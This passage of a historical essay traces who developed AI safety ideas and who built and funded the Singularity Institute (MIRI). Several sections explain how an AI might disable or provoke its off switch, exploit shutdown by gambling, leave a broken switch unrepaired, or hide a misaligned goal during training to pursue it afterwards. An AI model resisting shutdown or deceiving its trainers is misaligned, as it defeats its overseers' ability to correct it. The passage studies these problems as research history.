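With $n = 0.2$ and $s = 0.3$, the right-hand side is 0.56, so hurrying is worthwhile if the resulting risk from superintelligence is below 44 per cent. The conclusion depends heavily on how much hurrying adds to that risk. Bostrom recommended building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", which leaves open what to do when care and speed conflict.

Yudkowsky used the idea first, but Bostrom stated it as a general policy for any dangerous technology, and his name for it lasted. Both were writing in 2001, so the dates alone can't show whether Bostrom took the idea from Yudkowsky.

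### From Omohundro's drives to Bostrom's two theses

In 2012 Bostrom published *The Superintelligent Will*, which gave two of the field's central ideas their standard names. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals will pursue many of the same means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. Neither thesis is enough to support a warning about superintelligence without the other. Under the orthogonality thesis alone, a superintelligence could have a strange but harmless goal, but instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect that even a harmless-looking goal will bring the machine into conflict with people.

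Omohundro's drives were the main source for the second thesis, but Bostrom had published part of that argument five years earlier, in the 2003 paper. He reasoned there that a machine won't choose to replace its top goal. He found this reassuring at the time, because a superintelligence that starts out friendly would then not choose to stop being friendly. The same property also makes a mistake in the original goal hard to correct.

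The orthogonality thesis goes back to the park benches of 1998, but Bostrom made it harder to misunderstand in 2012 by defining intelligence. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* quotes his definition as "something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general". Intelligence in this sense doesn't include seeing that paperclips are pointless. Critics often object that a truly intelligent being would see this, but under Bostrom's definition they have to argue that good planning somehow brings good values with it. The thesis covers only which combinations of intelligence and values are possible, so somebody can accept it and still expect developers to build decent machines, as Goertzel's reply about randomly chosen minds shows.

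Sandberg writes that FHI "formalized many discussions in the nascent AI safety community" and gives these two theses as examples. This is fair, because people on the mailing lists had been arguing about both for years, and Bostrom turned the arguments into named claims in a philosophy journal, where other academics could cite and criticize them.

### Switching a machine off

Armstrong's work influenced research at Yudkowsky's institute. In a 2010 FHI report, he studied how to make a machine indifferent to certain events. In 2015 he wrote *Corrigibility* with Yudkowsky and two of Yudkowsky's colleagues, Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A corrigible AI is one that lets its makers correct it or switch it off. *Corrigibility* considers what value an AI should place on having its off switch pressed.

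Suppose the AI expects to score 10 if it carries on working. If shutdown is worth less than 10, it has a reason to disable the switch, and if shutdown is worth more, it has a reason to get somebody to press it. The obvious solution is to make shutdown worth exactly 10. But now offer the AI a gamble with an even chance of scoring 20 or nothing. Without the switch, the gamble is worth 10 on average, the same as the safe job. With the switch, the AI can get itself shut down whenever it loses and collect 10 anyway, so the gamble is worth

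$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 20 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 10 = 15$$

The AI will therefore take large risks and force a shutdown whenever they go badly. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* describes these three outcomes and concludes that none is close to ideal. This joint work addressed the problem Yudkowsky had raised in 2001, how to build a machine that accepts correction, and part of the approach came from Oxford.

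### Superintelligence

Bostrom began a book about existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew until it replaced the rest of the book. He circulated an early manuscript at an FHI conference in January 2011. In 2012, Muehlhauser expected the book to summarize a decade of published and unpublished work by both institutes. It came out in 2014 as *Superintelligence*.

Bostrom acknowledges these debts in *Superintelligence*. He credits coherent extrapolated volition to Yudkowsky and discusses it at length. He thanks dozens of people for helping to clarify his thinking, including Yudkowsky, Hanson, Legg and Anna Salamon of Yudkowsky's institute, and he thanks Muehlhauser and Shulman for especially detailed comments. He also writes that the influences on the book were too many to document fully, so its references probably understate what he took from conversations with Yudkowsky and others.

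Goertzel goes too far, though, in claiming that every idea in the book appears in Yudkowsky's earlier essays. The book's treatment of uploaded minds builds on FHI's 2007 workshop on brain emulation and on Hanson's economic work. Bostrom had also written in 2006 about a "singleton", a single agency that makes the world's most important decisions.

He also gave old arguments a form that outsiders could examine. In 1998 Yudkowsky and Max More had disagreed about whether a machine of human ability would quickly go far beyond it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the speed of improvement as a ratio:

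$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is the quality-adjusted effort going into improving it, and $R$, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system does its own research, $O$ grows with $I$. If $R$ stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If each improvement is harder than the last, so that $R$ rises in proportion to $I$, the two effects cancel out and intelligence grows at a constant rate. More and Yudkowsky had been disagreeing about $R$. None of the three had measured it, but Bostrom's readers could see what someone would need to measure.

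The book became a New York Times bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly, and in October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on future technologies. Yudkowsky had a large online following by 2014, but his papers on AI reached far fewer people than the book did. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* suggests that the publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed.

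FHI's later work owed less to Yudkowsky. In 2017 the institute started a programme on AI governance, which became its largest team and later left Oxford to become independent. In 2019 Eric Drexler, who had joined FHI in 2011, criticised the assumption that advanced AI would be a single agent with its own goals. He thought a collection of specialised AI services could provide most of the benefits with less danger. Yudkowsky's main arguments depend on the single-agent assumption, so by then FHI researchers were producing alternatives to his view as well as clearer versions of it.

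### FHI's closure and its final report

Being part of Oxford gave FHI prestige but also constrained it. In the early years, its researchers had to write papers that other academics would recognise, sometimes on less relevant subjects, to pay the bills. Sandberg complains that the university made it almost impossible to hire anyone without a conventional academic background. The Singularity Institute had no such restriction. FHI could publish Yudkowsky and invite him to speak, but it would have struggled to hire him.

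In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from hiring and raising money, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Former staff told Ough that the faculty had meant to stifle their work, but one of them also wrote that being uncooperative had badly hurt FHI. The dispute seems to have been about administration and what counts as good research, and there is no sign that FHI's views on AI caused it. In its closing statement, FHI wrote that leading AI companies, government agencies and specialised research centres now worked on topics that had once barely survived in a single philosophy department.

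Sandberg says very little about the Singularity Institute in the final report. It appears under its later name in the caption to the breakfast photograph. He names Yudkowsky once in the main text, as a speaker in 2008, and elsewhere only in footnotes to joint publications. He credits Overcoming Bias with seeding LessWrong but does not mention that Yudkowsky wrote much of Overcoming Bias and founded LessWrong. He calls Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk a sibling of FHI but does not use that word for the Singularity Institute.

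Sandberg warns that his history is neither complete nor unbiased, and concedes that for many of its topics FHI's outside associates did "the lion's share of field building". Muehlhauser's 2012 narrative had the opposite slant, and in it he apologised for giving Yudkowsky more space than Bostrom or Hanson, explaining that he and Yudkowsky worked together.

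## AI risk theory on LessWrong by other authors

Yudkowsky is LessWrong's best-known author, so readers can easily credit him with theory that other people published there. Even the site's users have found it hard to say which ideas are his. In *Discussion*, one user asked for a list of Yudkowsky's accomplishments apart from popularising ideas, because he had not known how to answer a critic who said that Yudkowsky only pretended to be an AI researcher. Bylines and dates resolve much of this uncertainty. Other people wrote most of the theory, and some of them thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood the problem.

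### Hanson's side of the takeoff debate

Hanson wrote about half of the 2008 takeoff debate. Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI could behave like Enrico Fermi's pile, the first nuclear reactor. Each generation of neutrons in the pile was about 1.0006 times as large as the last, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If the factor had been slightly below 1, the reaction would have died out. A small gain in an AI's ability to improve itself might cross a similar threshold, and one project could then get far ahead of the rest of the world.

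Hanson started from economic history. He roughly estimated that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would reduce the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, so he also expected machine intelligence to bring extremely fast growth. But the first farmers and factory owners did not take over the world, because others copied or traded with them, and he expected the same with AI. In his view, intelligence consists of many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, and a project that buys and copies these from others will stay close to its rivals.

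Hanson also objected to Yudkowsky's reasoning with concepts that Yudkowsky had devised himself, such as "optimization power", because nobody had tested them on cases where the outcome was known. Yudkowsky replied that humans had outstripped chimpanzees after fairly small changes to the brain, and that chimpanzees got no share of the gains. Both men were generalising from very few cases. Hanson's argument also assumes that a leading project would find trade worthwhile, but a project with a large enough lead might not.

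Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed. Hanson titled his closing post *What Core Argument?*, and Yudkowsky titled his *What I Think, If Not Why*. They debated the question again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky's longest later treatment of the subject, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, is about the returns an AI would get from investing its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. An economist would frame the question this way, and Yudkowsky's framing may come partly from Hanson.

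### Counterfactual mugging

A decision theory is a rule for choosing between actions. Yudkowsky thought that a Friendly AI would need a better one than philosophers had found, because an AI that can rewrite itself may discard a rule it expects to do badly. His main test was Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box or both the closed box and an open box holding $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory considers only what your action will cause. Your choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so the theory recommends taking both, and people who follow it usually leave with $1,000.

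Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), you should choose as if you were determining the result of the calculation your brain is carrying out. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecast your choice by working through the same calculation, so if the result is "take one box", the closed box is full.

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the start of LessWrong to February 2009. On 19 March, Vladimir Nesov posted *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), which describes a case that TDT did not handle well. Omega, a perfectly honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000 only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Omega now tells you that the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

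Judged before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

$$0.5 \times 10{,}000 - 0.5 \times 100 = 4{,}950 \text{ dollars}$$

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But after tails, paying costs $100 and brings nothing in return. In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, another contributor called the resulting argument the biggest hornet's nest he had ever seen on the site.

Timeless Decision Theory (TDT) takes account of everything you know before it compares actions. You know the coin landed tails, so TDT leaves out the branch with the $10,000 and counts only the loss. Some LessWrong readers concluded that TDT refuses to pay. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* calls TDT's answer undefined and notes that Yudkowsky argued for paying if the problem will recur. He wrote about such cases in the post *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*.

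### Wei Dai's solution

Wei Dai offered a different approach in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009), explaining that there seemed to be "little hope" of Yudkowsky publishing TDT any time soon. Dai treated the agent as a program and the world as a larger program that runs it. The agent chooses the output that would make the larger program turn out best. It never discards the branches that its evidence seems to rule out, so people later called the approach updateless decision theory (UDT).

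Dai worked through Nesov's case with the sides of the coin swapped and $100 in the AI's account at the start. An AI that pays ends up with nothing if it loses the toss and $10,100 if it wins, an average of $5,050. An AI that refuses has $100 either way, so paying again comes out $4,950 ahead on average.

Omega doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it predicts payment with probability $p$ when the agent would in fact pay, and with probability $q$ when the agent would refuse. Paying is the better policy if

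$$0.5 \times 10{,}000 \times (p - q) > 0.5 \times 100, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p - q > 0.01$$

A predictor only slightly better than chance is therefore good enough.

The first version of UDT had a flaw, which Dai corrected in February 2010. Suppose Omega copies you, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and pays each of them $10 if they choose different letters, A or B, without talking. Copy 1 can work out the best output for the input "1", but A and B look equally good, and so they do to copy 2. They need a plan that covers both inputs. The corrected theory picks one. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a plan $f$, which assigns an output to every possible input, as

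$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

where $E$ is a way the world might go, $M(f,E)$ is how likely it is if the agent follows $f$, and $U(E)$ is how good it is. The agent finds the best plan before it looks at any input, then does whatever that plan prescribes. In Nesov's case, the best plan includes "pay if asked".

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains why this matters for AI. An agent that follows either of the two most common decision theories refuses to pay when Omega asks, but would approve of paying if asked beforehand. An AI that uses either theory therefore has a reason to rewrite itself, which is risky.

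Academic philosophers have mostly been unimpressed by this family of theories. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a later paper in which Yudkowsky and Soares set out functional decision theory, a successor to TDT and UDT. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he considers a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. You can see what is in them, so taking both is certain to get you $1,000 more, even though people who take one box usually end up richer. Schwarz thinks their wealth only shows that the predictor rewards irrational people. By the same reasoning, someone who pays Omega after tails just loses $100. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the two sides as being at an impasse, and its author suspects that they are trying to do different things.

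In his 2012 narrative history, Muehlhauser at first wrote that discussions on LessWrong had produced advances in decision theory and that Yudkowsky had summarised some of them in his 2010 paper on TDT. Nesov objected in the comments. As he understood it, the paper presented Yudkowsky's own results and the forum had barely affected it, while the forum had produced the many variants of UDT, which used some of TDT's ideas but did not develop TDT directly. Muehlhauser changed the sentence to say that Yudkowsky had summarised "his earlier results". Nesov thus credited TDT to Yudkowsky alone and UDT to others. He was well placed to know, having helped with UDT himself.

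Dai's theory was also useful to people outside the institute. At FHI, Armstrong developed a method for making decisions when there may be several copies of you. In *Anthropic Decision Theory*, he calls it "nothing but the Anthropic version" of UDT and functional decision theory.

### Strategy papers by Shulman and Salamon

Shulman did much of the early work on who will build superintelligence, how suddenly it will arrive and whether governments could slow it down. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists nine formal papers by him between 2009 and 2012, not counting a conference presentation. Yudkowsky co-wrote one, the statement of the institute's purpose. The others include a 2009 paper on arms control and collaborations with Sandberg and Bostrom at Oxford. Shulman had been writing for Overcoming Bias since December 2006, and he contributed two posts on brain emulation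 during the takeoff debate.

In 2010 he and Sandberg asked what happens if software, and not computing power, is the last obstacle to human-level AI. Hardware would keep getting cheaper while programmers looked for the right design. If its price halves every two years and the design comes 20 years after the hardware is good enough, the money that would once have run a single AI will run

$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

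of them. The change could then be very abrupt, even if no single program improved itself quickly. This gives Yudkowsky's conclusion some support by a different route, and it depends on something people can measure, the price of computing.

Salamon worked on the point that divided Hanson and Yudkowsky. In a 2010 paper, she and two co-authors asked whether general intelligence follows from a few simple principles, as much of physics does, or needs a large collection of special-purpose solutions. One team might find a few principles and race ahead, whereas needing a large collection would make Hanson's picture of many projects trading with each other more likely. The paper left the question open. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote an overview of the subject for an academic book, which opens with the cautious claims that humans "may" create human-level AI this century and that an intelligence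 explosion "may" follow shortly afterwards.

### From Armstrong's indifference to Logical Induction

Armstrong was working on how to control a powerful AI more than a year before LessWrong opened. His unpublished manuscript *Chaining God* is dated October 2007. In his 2010 report on utility indifference, he proposed a way to stop an AI from caring whether people switch it off. If they do, the AI receives exactly the value it would have expected at that moment if the switch had failed.

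This removes the incentive to gamble for 20 or nothing, which a fixed shutdown payment of 10 had made worth 15. Under Armstrong's rule, an AI that has already lost expects nothing more from carrying on, so it also gets nothing for being switched off, and the gamble is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 20 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0 = 10$$

which is no better than the safe job. But an indifferent AI acts as if the switch will never work. If repairing a broken switch would cost it even a tiny amount, it leaves the switch broken, and it has no reason to fit one to any new AI it builds.

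*Corrigibility* (2015) turned these failures into a list of requirements for an AI. It should tolerate correction, not deceive or manipulate its programmers, repair its safety measures or at least report that they have broken, and pass all of this on to any system it creates. The paper examined several ways to write such a goal, including Armstrong's, and found none that satisfied every requirement. Yudkowsky is listed third of its four authors, and Robert Miles, who later became known for his videos on AI safety, came up with the word "corrigibility".

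*Logical Induction* (2016) is probably the most admired mathematical result from Yudkowsky's institute. Scott Garrabrant wrote it with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor, and Yudkowsky was not an author. It addresses the question, which Dai had left open in 2009, of how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet had time to check. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. It therefore assigns a probability of 0 or 1 to the claim that some very distant digit of π is a 7, which doesn't help anyone who can't compute the digit.

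Garrabrant and his co-authors treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if a claim turns out to be true. They require that no trader with a realistic amount of computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Suppose the market prices a long series of claims like the one about π at 50 cents each, although only one in ten is true. A trader who sells a share in each will make an average of 40 cents a share for as long as the mistake lasts. Prices have to fall towards 10 cents to stop him. Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that an algorithm can meet this requirement for all such traders at once, but it is far too slow to run in practice and guarantees good probabilities only in the long run.

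### Christiano and the authors of Risks from Learned Optimization

Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, posted on LessWrong as a student and co-wrote a paper on logic with Yudkowsky and two others in 2013. He then worked on how to make the systems that engineers were already training do what people want, whereas Yudkowsky's institute wanted to understand intelligent agents mathematically before anyone built one. Christiano developed his programme mainly on his own blog and, from 2017, at OpenAI.

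Its first part is to learn a goal from human judgements. In a 2017 paper, Christiano and five co-authors from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg, showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A second program learned to score clips so that the scores predicted the answers. If two clips score $r_1$ and $r_2$, it expects people to prefer the first with probability

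$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

so a clip that scores one point higher should win about 73 per cent of the time. The robot then practised to raise its score. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach it a backflip, a movement that is hard to specify in code. AI companies later used versions of this method to train chatbots, which makes it one of the field's most widely used results, and it owes little to Yudkowsky.

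People can't judge work they don't understand, so the second part of the programme, iterated amplification, gives the judges AI assistants. A person with several assistants can break a hard question into easier ones, and engineers train the next AI to imitate the whole group. That AI becomes the assistant in the next round. In 2018 Yudkowsky objected that small faults in each assistant could add up and that a system made of safe parts isn't necessarily safe. The companies haven't relied on amplification to make their systems more capable, and in *Some of Eliezer's founder effects on the AI alignment/x-safety field*, Dai wonders whether language models reason too poorly for it to work.

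Christiano also rejected Yudkowsky's view of the takeoff. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. People would then have time to learn from powerful but imperfect systems, and much of his programme depends on that time.

In 2019, Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Garrabrant published *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which they also posted on LessWrong as a series. They pointed out that training rewards a system for its behaviour, and that a system can behave well while pursuing a goal its trainers never intended. Evolution, for example, selected humans for having descendants, but humans want sex, food and status, and many use contraception. The paper named this problem "inner alignment", and called the older problem of choosing the right goal to train for "outer alignment".

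A system might even have a reason to hide the difference. Suppose it performs 10 tasks in training and 1,000 afterwards, and wants something its trainers don't reward. If it pursues its own goal from the start, it succeeds 10 times before training removes that goal. If it behaves as its trainers wish until training ends, it can succeed 1,000 times. To hide its goal for this reason, the system must understand that it is in training and care about what comes later. The authors did not claim that any system of the time did so.

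Yudkowsky had some of these ideas first. He wrote in 2007 that evolution had produced creatures that don't themselves aim to maximise their offspring, and he later used the phrase "optimization daemons" for unwanted optimisers that arise inside a larger search. In a footnote to "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), Evan Hubinger and his co-authors called the framework around that phrase potentially misleading and said they hoped to replace it. They largely succeeded. Yudkowsky's admirers use the paper's term when they explain the paperclip story as a failure of "inner alignment".

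### Did Yudkowsky set their agenda?

Someone who believes Yudkowsky created the field alone can accept that other people wrote these works and still argue that they were working on his problems, on his website or at his institute. The table shows how far that is true of each work.

| Work | Authors | Written at or for | Yudkowsky's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff debate, 2008 | Hanson, Yudkowsky and guests | Overcoming Bias | Wrote about half |
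| Counterfactual mugging, 2009 | Nesov | LessWrong | Founded the site |
| Updateless decision theory, 2009 | Dai | LessWrong | Gave hints that prompted it |
| Utility indifference, 2010 | Armstrong | FHI | None known |
| *Corrigibility*, 2015 | Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky, Armstrong | His institute and FHI | Co-author; raised the problem in 2001 |
| *Logical Induction*, 2016 | Garrabrant and four others | His institute | Inspired the wider programme |
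| Learning from human preferences, 2017 | Christiano and five others | OpenAI and DeepMind | None visible |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization*, 2019 | Hubinger and four others | LessWrong, among others | Had an earlier version of the idea |

Dai's account is the best evidence for the view that Yudkowsky created the field single-handedly. Dai had written on other mailing lists since 1994, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, and he was interested in both decision theory and AI safety before LessWrong existed. But he writes that he didn't connect the two until he saw Yudkowsky's hints, and that by then he had mostly given up hope of interesting anyone in his ideas. He also accepted the conventional view that it is rational to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky was withholding TDT to test whether others could rediscover it, and had asked people at the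 institute to try. Dai recalls that none of them came close before he posted UDT, which combined a guess at Yudkowsky's idea with his own work and other people's, mainly Nesov's.

So Yudkowsky supplied the question, part of the answer and an audience. Dai calls it a "fluke" that decision theory became central to AI safety. He points out that AI companies, where Yudkowsky has less influence, show little public interest in it, and that academic philosophers who study decision theory show little interest in UDT. Another commenter replied that similar ideas would have become popular once people thought seriously about digital minds, and that safety researchers at the companies discuss them in private. Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, was already looking independently for a theory that recommends taking one box, though he was never convinced that UDT was the right one.

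The institute's mathematical work also partly fits the defender's account. Timelines Wiki dates the field's turn towards a technical agenda to 2014. That year Soares and Fallenstein wrote the institute's agenda, which included decision theory, reasoning under mathematical uncertainty and corrigibility. Yudkowsky had been thinking about most of these subjects for years, but Soares and Fallenstein did much of the work of setting the agenda by turning them into a list of problems that a newcomer could start on.

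The defender's answer doesn't work for Hanson or Armstrong, who were studying the subject before LessWrong opened and had jobs elsewhere. It doesn't work well for Christiano either. He knew Yudkowsky's agenda thoroughly and had contributed to it, but chose another because he disagreed about what the problem was. Dai was more sympathetic, but he writes that he argued from the beginning against what he saw as Yudkowsky's main plan, to race to build a Friendly AI before somebody built an unfriendly one. Yudkowsky provoked some of this disagreement, and critics who argued with him for ten years clearly learned something from him, but those who developed rival programmes deserve the credit for them.

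## Who built and paid for the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) incorporated the Singularity Institute in Georgia on 27 July 2000. MIRI, as the institute is now called, still names all three as founders. According to its tax filings, donor lists and announcements, other people ran it from 2004 onwards, and a few rich donors paid for most of its work.

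### The Atkinses' contribution

Yudkowsky proposed an institute in his 1999 plan, but it was only an idea on a web page until Atkins and Stoeckel joined him. They discussed it with him at the Foresight Institute gathering in May 2000 and provided the first funding. In April 2001 Yudkowsky, signing as a research fellow, announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) that the institute could now accept tax-deductible donations.

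From 2002 to 2005, the institute paid Yudkowsky research grants instead of a salary, according to *SIAI* (2011), a reading of the tax filings by a prospective donor with no ties to the institute. According to notes in the filings, none of that money came from the public, because he was also an officer. It most likely came from the Atkinses, though *SIAI* doesn't name a source. If so, they supported Yudkowsky while he gave up his old view of superintelligence and wrote *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*.

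Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the purpose the institute gave on its first tax form: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The word "Friendly" suggests that safety was part of the aim almost from the start. But nonprofits file these forms after the year ends, so the wording may date from 2001, when Yudkowsky was finishing *Creating Friendly AI*. In 2007, seven years after it opened, the institute added fostering a research community to its stated purpose. By 2013 that purpose was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and the institute would build such a machine itself only "as necessary".

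The institute achieved little as an organisation in its first few years. In 2001 it put a developer named Dmitriy Myshkin in charge of Flare, Yudkowsky's programming language, and cancelled the project in 2003. That April Yudkowsky told readers of SL4 that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". *SIAI* gives the institute's balance at the end of 2004 as about $32,450.

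### Tyler Emerson and Peter Thiel

Tyler Emerson became the institute's executive director in March 2004. In its announcement, the institute described his field as nonprofit management, marketing and fundraising, skills it had lacked. In February 2005 it moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, where most of its later donors and speakers were.

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, first gave money that winter. He offered to match other people's gifts up to $100,000, though writers usually describe this as a donation of $100,000 in February 2006. The drive ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006 and reached the limit, so other donors gave $100,000 too. Thiel also joined the advisory board that February. Muehlhauser later wrote that the institute as people knew it in 2012 began with this gift. If so, Thiel and Emerson, who was in charge at the time, were at least partly responsible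 for its existence.

The institute quickly came to depend on a few people. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, which together made up most of its public support that year. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* (2019) reports that Thiel put up half of a $400,000 matching fund in 2007, or $200,000. The $125,000 figure in *SIAI* is more reliable because it comes from the tax filings, though Thiel may have pledged more than he paid that year.

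Under Emerson, the institute also did work that no one would have expected from Yudkowsky's writings. Goertzel became its director of research in 2007, though he remembers this happening some years earlier. In 2008 the institute gave a grant to help start OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source project to build AGI, and Google paid for eleven interns to work on it that summer. By then Yudkowsky had been warning for years about building AGI before anyone knew how to make it safe. Goertzel stepped down in 2010, after Emerson had left and the institute had lost interest in OpenCog.

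### The Singularity Summits

The Singularity Summit was an annual conference on the future of AI and other technologies, first held at Stanford on 13 May 2006. Yudkowsky, Thiel and Kurzweil usually get the credit for starting it, but Timelines lists it among the achievements of Emerson's leadership. Their contributions are hard to separate. Thiel and Kurzweil had fame and contacts, but somebody on the staff had to organise the event.

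Speakers at the first Summit included Bostrom, Drexler, Max More, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who opposes much of what transhumanists want. Later speakers included the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the philosopher David Chalmers and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker. Most of them did not work on AI risk, and the 2008 speaker list doesn't include Yudkowsky.

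Admission to the Summit was free until 2008, when the institute began to charge fees and accept sponsors. The 2007 Summit cost the institute $101,577. By 2010 the event made a small surplus, and in 2011 the institute earned $282,134 from its programmes, almost all of it from the Summit. This was 30 per cent of its total income, but most of it went back into running the event, so the Summit was more useful for bringing in people than for raising money.

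Muehlhauser wrote that the Summits gave the institute much of its access to cultural, academic and business elites. The speaker lists support this claim. Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Stuart Russell, spoke in 2007, and the book's 2009 edition was the first to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded DeepMind. Neither case proves that the Summit had an effect, since Legg had known Yudkowsky's ideas for years and Norvig could have read them online. The Summit also can't explain Thiel's support, because he was already a donor and adviser when it began.

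Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011. In his published notes, he remarks that many impressive people had spoken at the Summit but few of them explicitly endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out (Karnofsky, 2011).

In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, which did not continue it in the same form. The institute reported $332,324 from asset sales in its tax filings for 2012 and $365,806 for 2013, and much of this probably came from the deal. One supporter, Joshua Fox, welcomed the sale because he thought the Summit had always been "off-topic".

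### Michael Vassar's presidency

Emerson left in early 2009, and Michael Vassar became president. That November an intern, Amy Willey, discovered a theft of $118,803, almost a fifth of the $631,794 the institute took in that year and more than Thiel's first gift. Timelines attributes the theft to a contractor in one entry and to two former employees in another. Willey became chief compliance officer a month later, then chief operating officer, and she produced the last three Summits.

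In 2009 the institute also started a Visiting Fellows Program, which brought in students and other newcomers for a few weeks or months. Many of them had discovered the institute through LessWrong, so Yudkowsky did much of the recruiting through his writing, even when other people ran the programme. In early 2011 the programme cost about $15,000 a month, and staff told Karnofsky that it had almost paid for itself in donations.

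Karnofsky's notes give the best picture of the institute's size at the time. It had four full-time employees and spent about $500,000 a year:

- Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 and was turning the Sequences into two books.
- Vassar earned $60,000. He wanted to assemble experts to make sense of research on subjects such as diet, partly to show that his group was good at reasoning.
- Willey earned about $50,000 as chief operating officer.
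- Salamon earned $36,000 and was working with Shulman to publish the group's ideas in academic journals.

A few others received $1,500 a month with room and board. Staff estimated that the institute had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, of which Thiel gave $250,000, or between 36 and 50 per cent.

In May 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. He accepted that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, but he doubted that the institute's team could prevent it. He had asked the staff for patents, publications or products as evidence of unusual ability. They replied that Yudkowsky had changed direction several times, and that publishing general advances in AI could help somebody build a dangerous system. They weren't asking for more money at that point.

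*SIAI* reports that its author had expected to find many small donors and was badly wrong. The study is not neutral, since its author had pledged a donation before starting it and decided afterward to give more. But its main warnings are that the institute relied too heavily on a few people and had less than a year's spending in reserve.

### Muehlhauser's reforms

Luke Muehlhauser joined as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November. Vassar left to start a medical research company, though ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a database of the institute's tax filings, lists him as an unpaid director in 2014.

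According to Muehlhauser, the institute published its first strategic plan and started its first donor database only in 2011, when it was eleven years old. It also revised its bylaws, adopted standard bookkeeping and began publishing monthly progress reports. In March 2012 he wrote that it had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming that year than it had published from 2001 to 2011. He gave no numbers, and forthcoming papers can be late. *Singularity Hypotheses*, an academic collection with chapters by the institute's researchers, did not come out until April 2013. The comparison mainly shows how few peer-reviewed papers the institute had produced before 2012.

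Muehlhauser was describing his own work. Timelines says that people credit him with turning the institute around, but the evidence it cites is weaker than it looks. One of its three sources is a comment by Muehlhauser himself, and another is a comment by an anonymous LessWrong user. The third is by Nate Soares, who succeeded him.

The institute's accounts are better evidence. At the end of 2011 it had $430,443 in net assets, enough for about five months at that year's rate of spending. At the end of 2014 it had $2.19 million, enough for more than two years. The asset sales and a smaller budget after the Summit explain part of the improvement. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists independent accountants' reports for every year from 2012, the first full year under Muehlhauser, but none for earlier years.

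He also narrowed the institute's work. It took its present name in January 2013, and in April it announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematical research on Friendly AI. It held the first of a series of research workshops in November 2012 and hired several researchers in March 2014, including Soares. Timelines counts 29 Google Scholar results mentioning the new name in 2013 and 128 in 2017. The count for 2012 was 6, but the institute still had its old name then, so the increase from 2012 to 2013 means little.

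### Soares, Bourgon and much larger gifts

Muehlhauser left in May 2015 for Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky had helped found, and Soares took over. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000, although it disagreed with parts of the institute's technical approach. It added $3.75 million in 2017, $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, each to cover two or three years. Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, paid $1.46 million of the 2020 grant.

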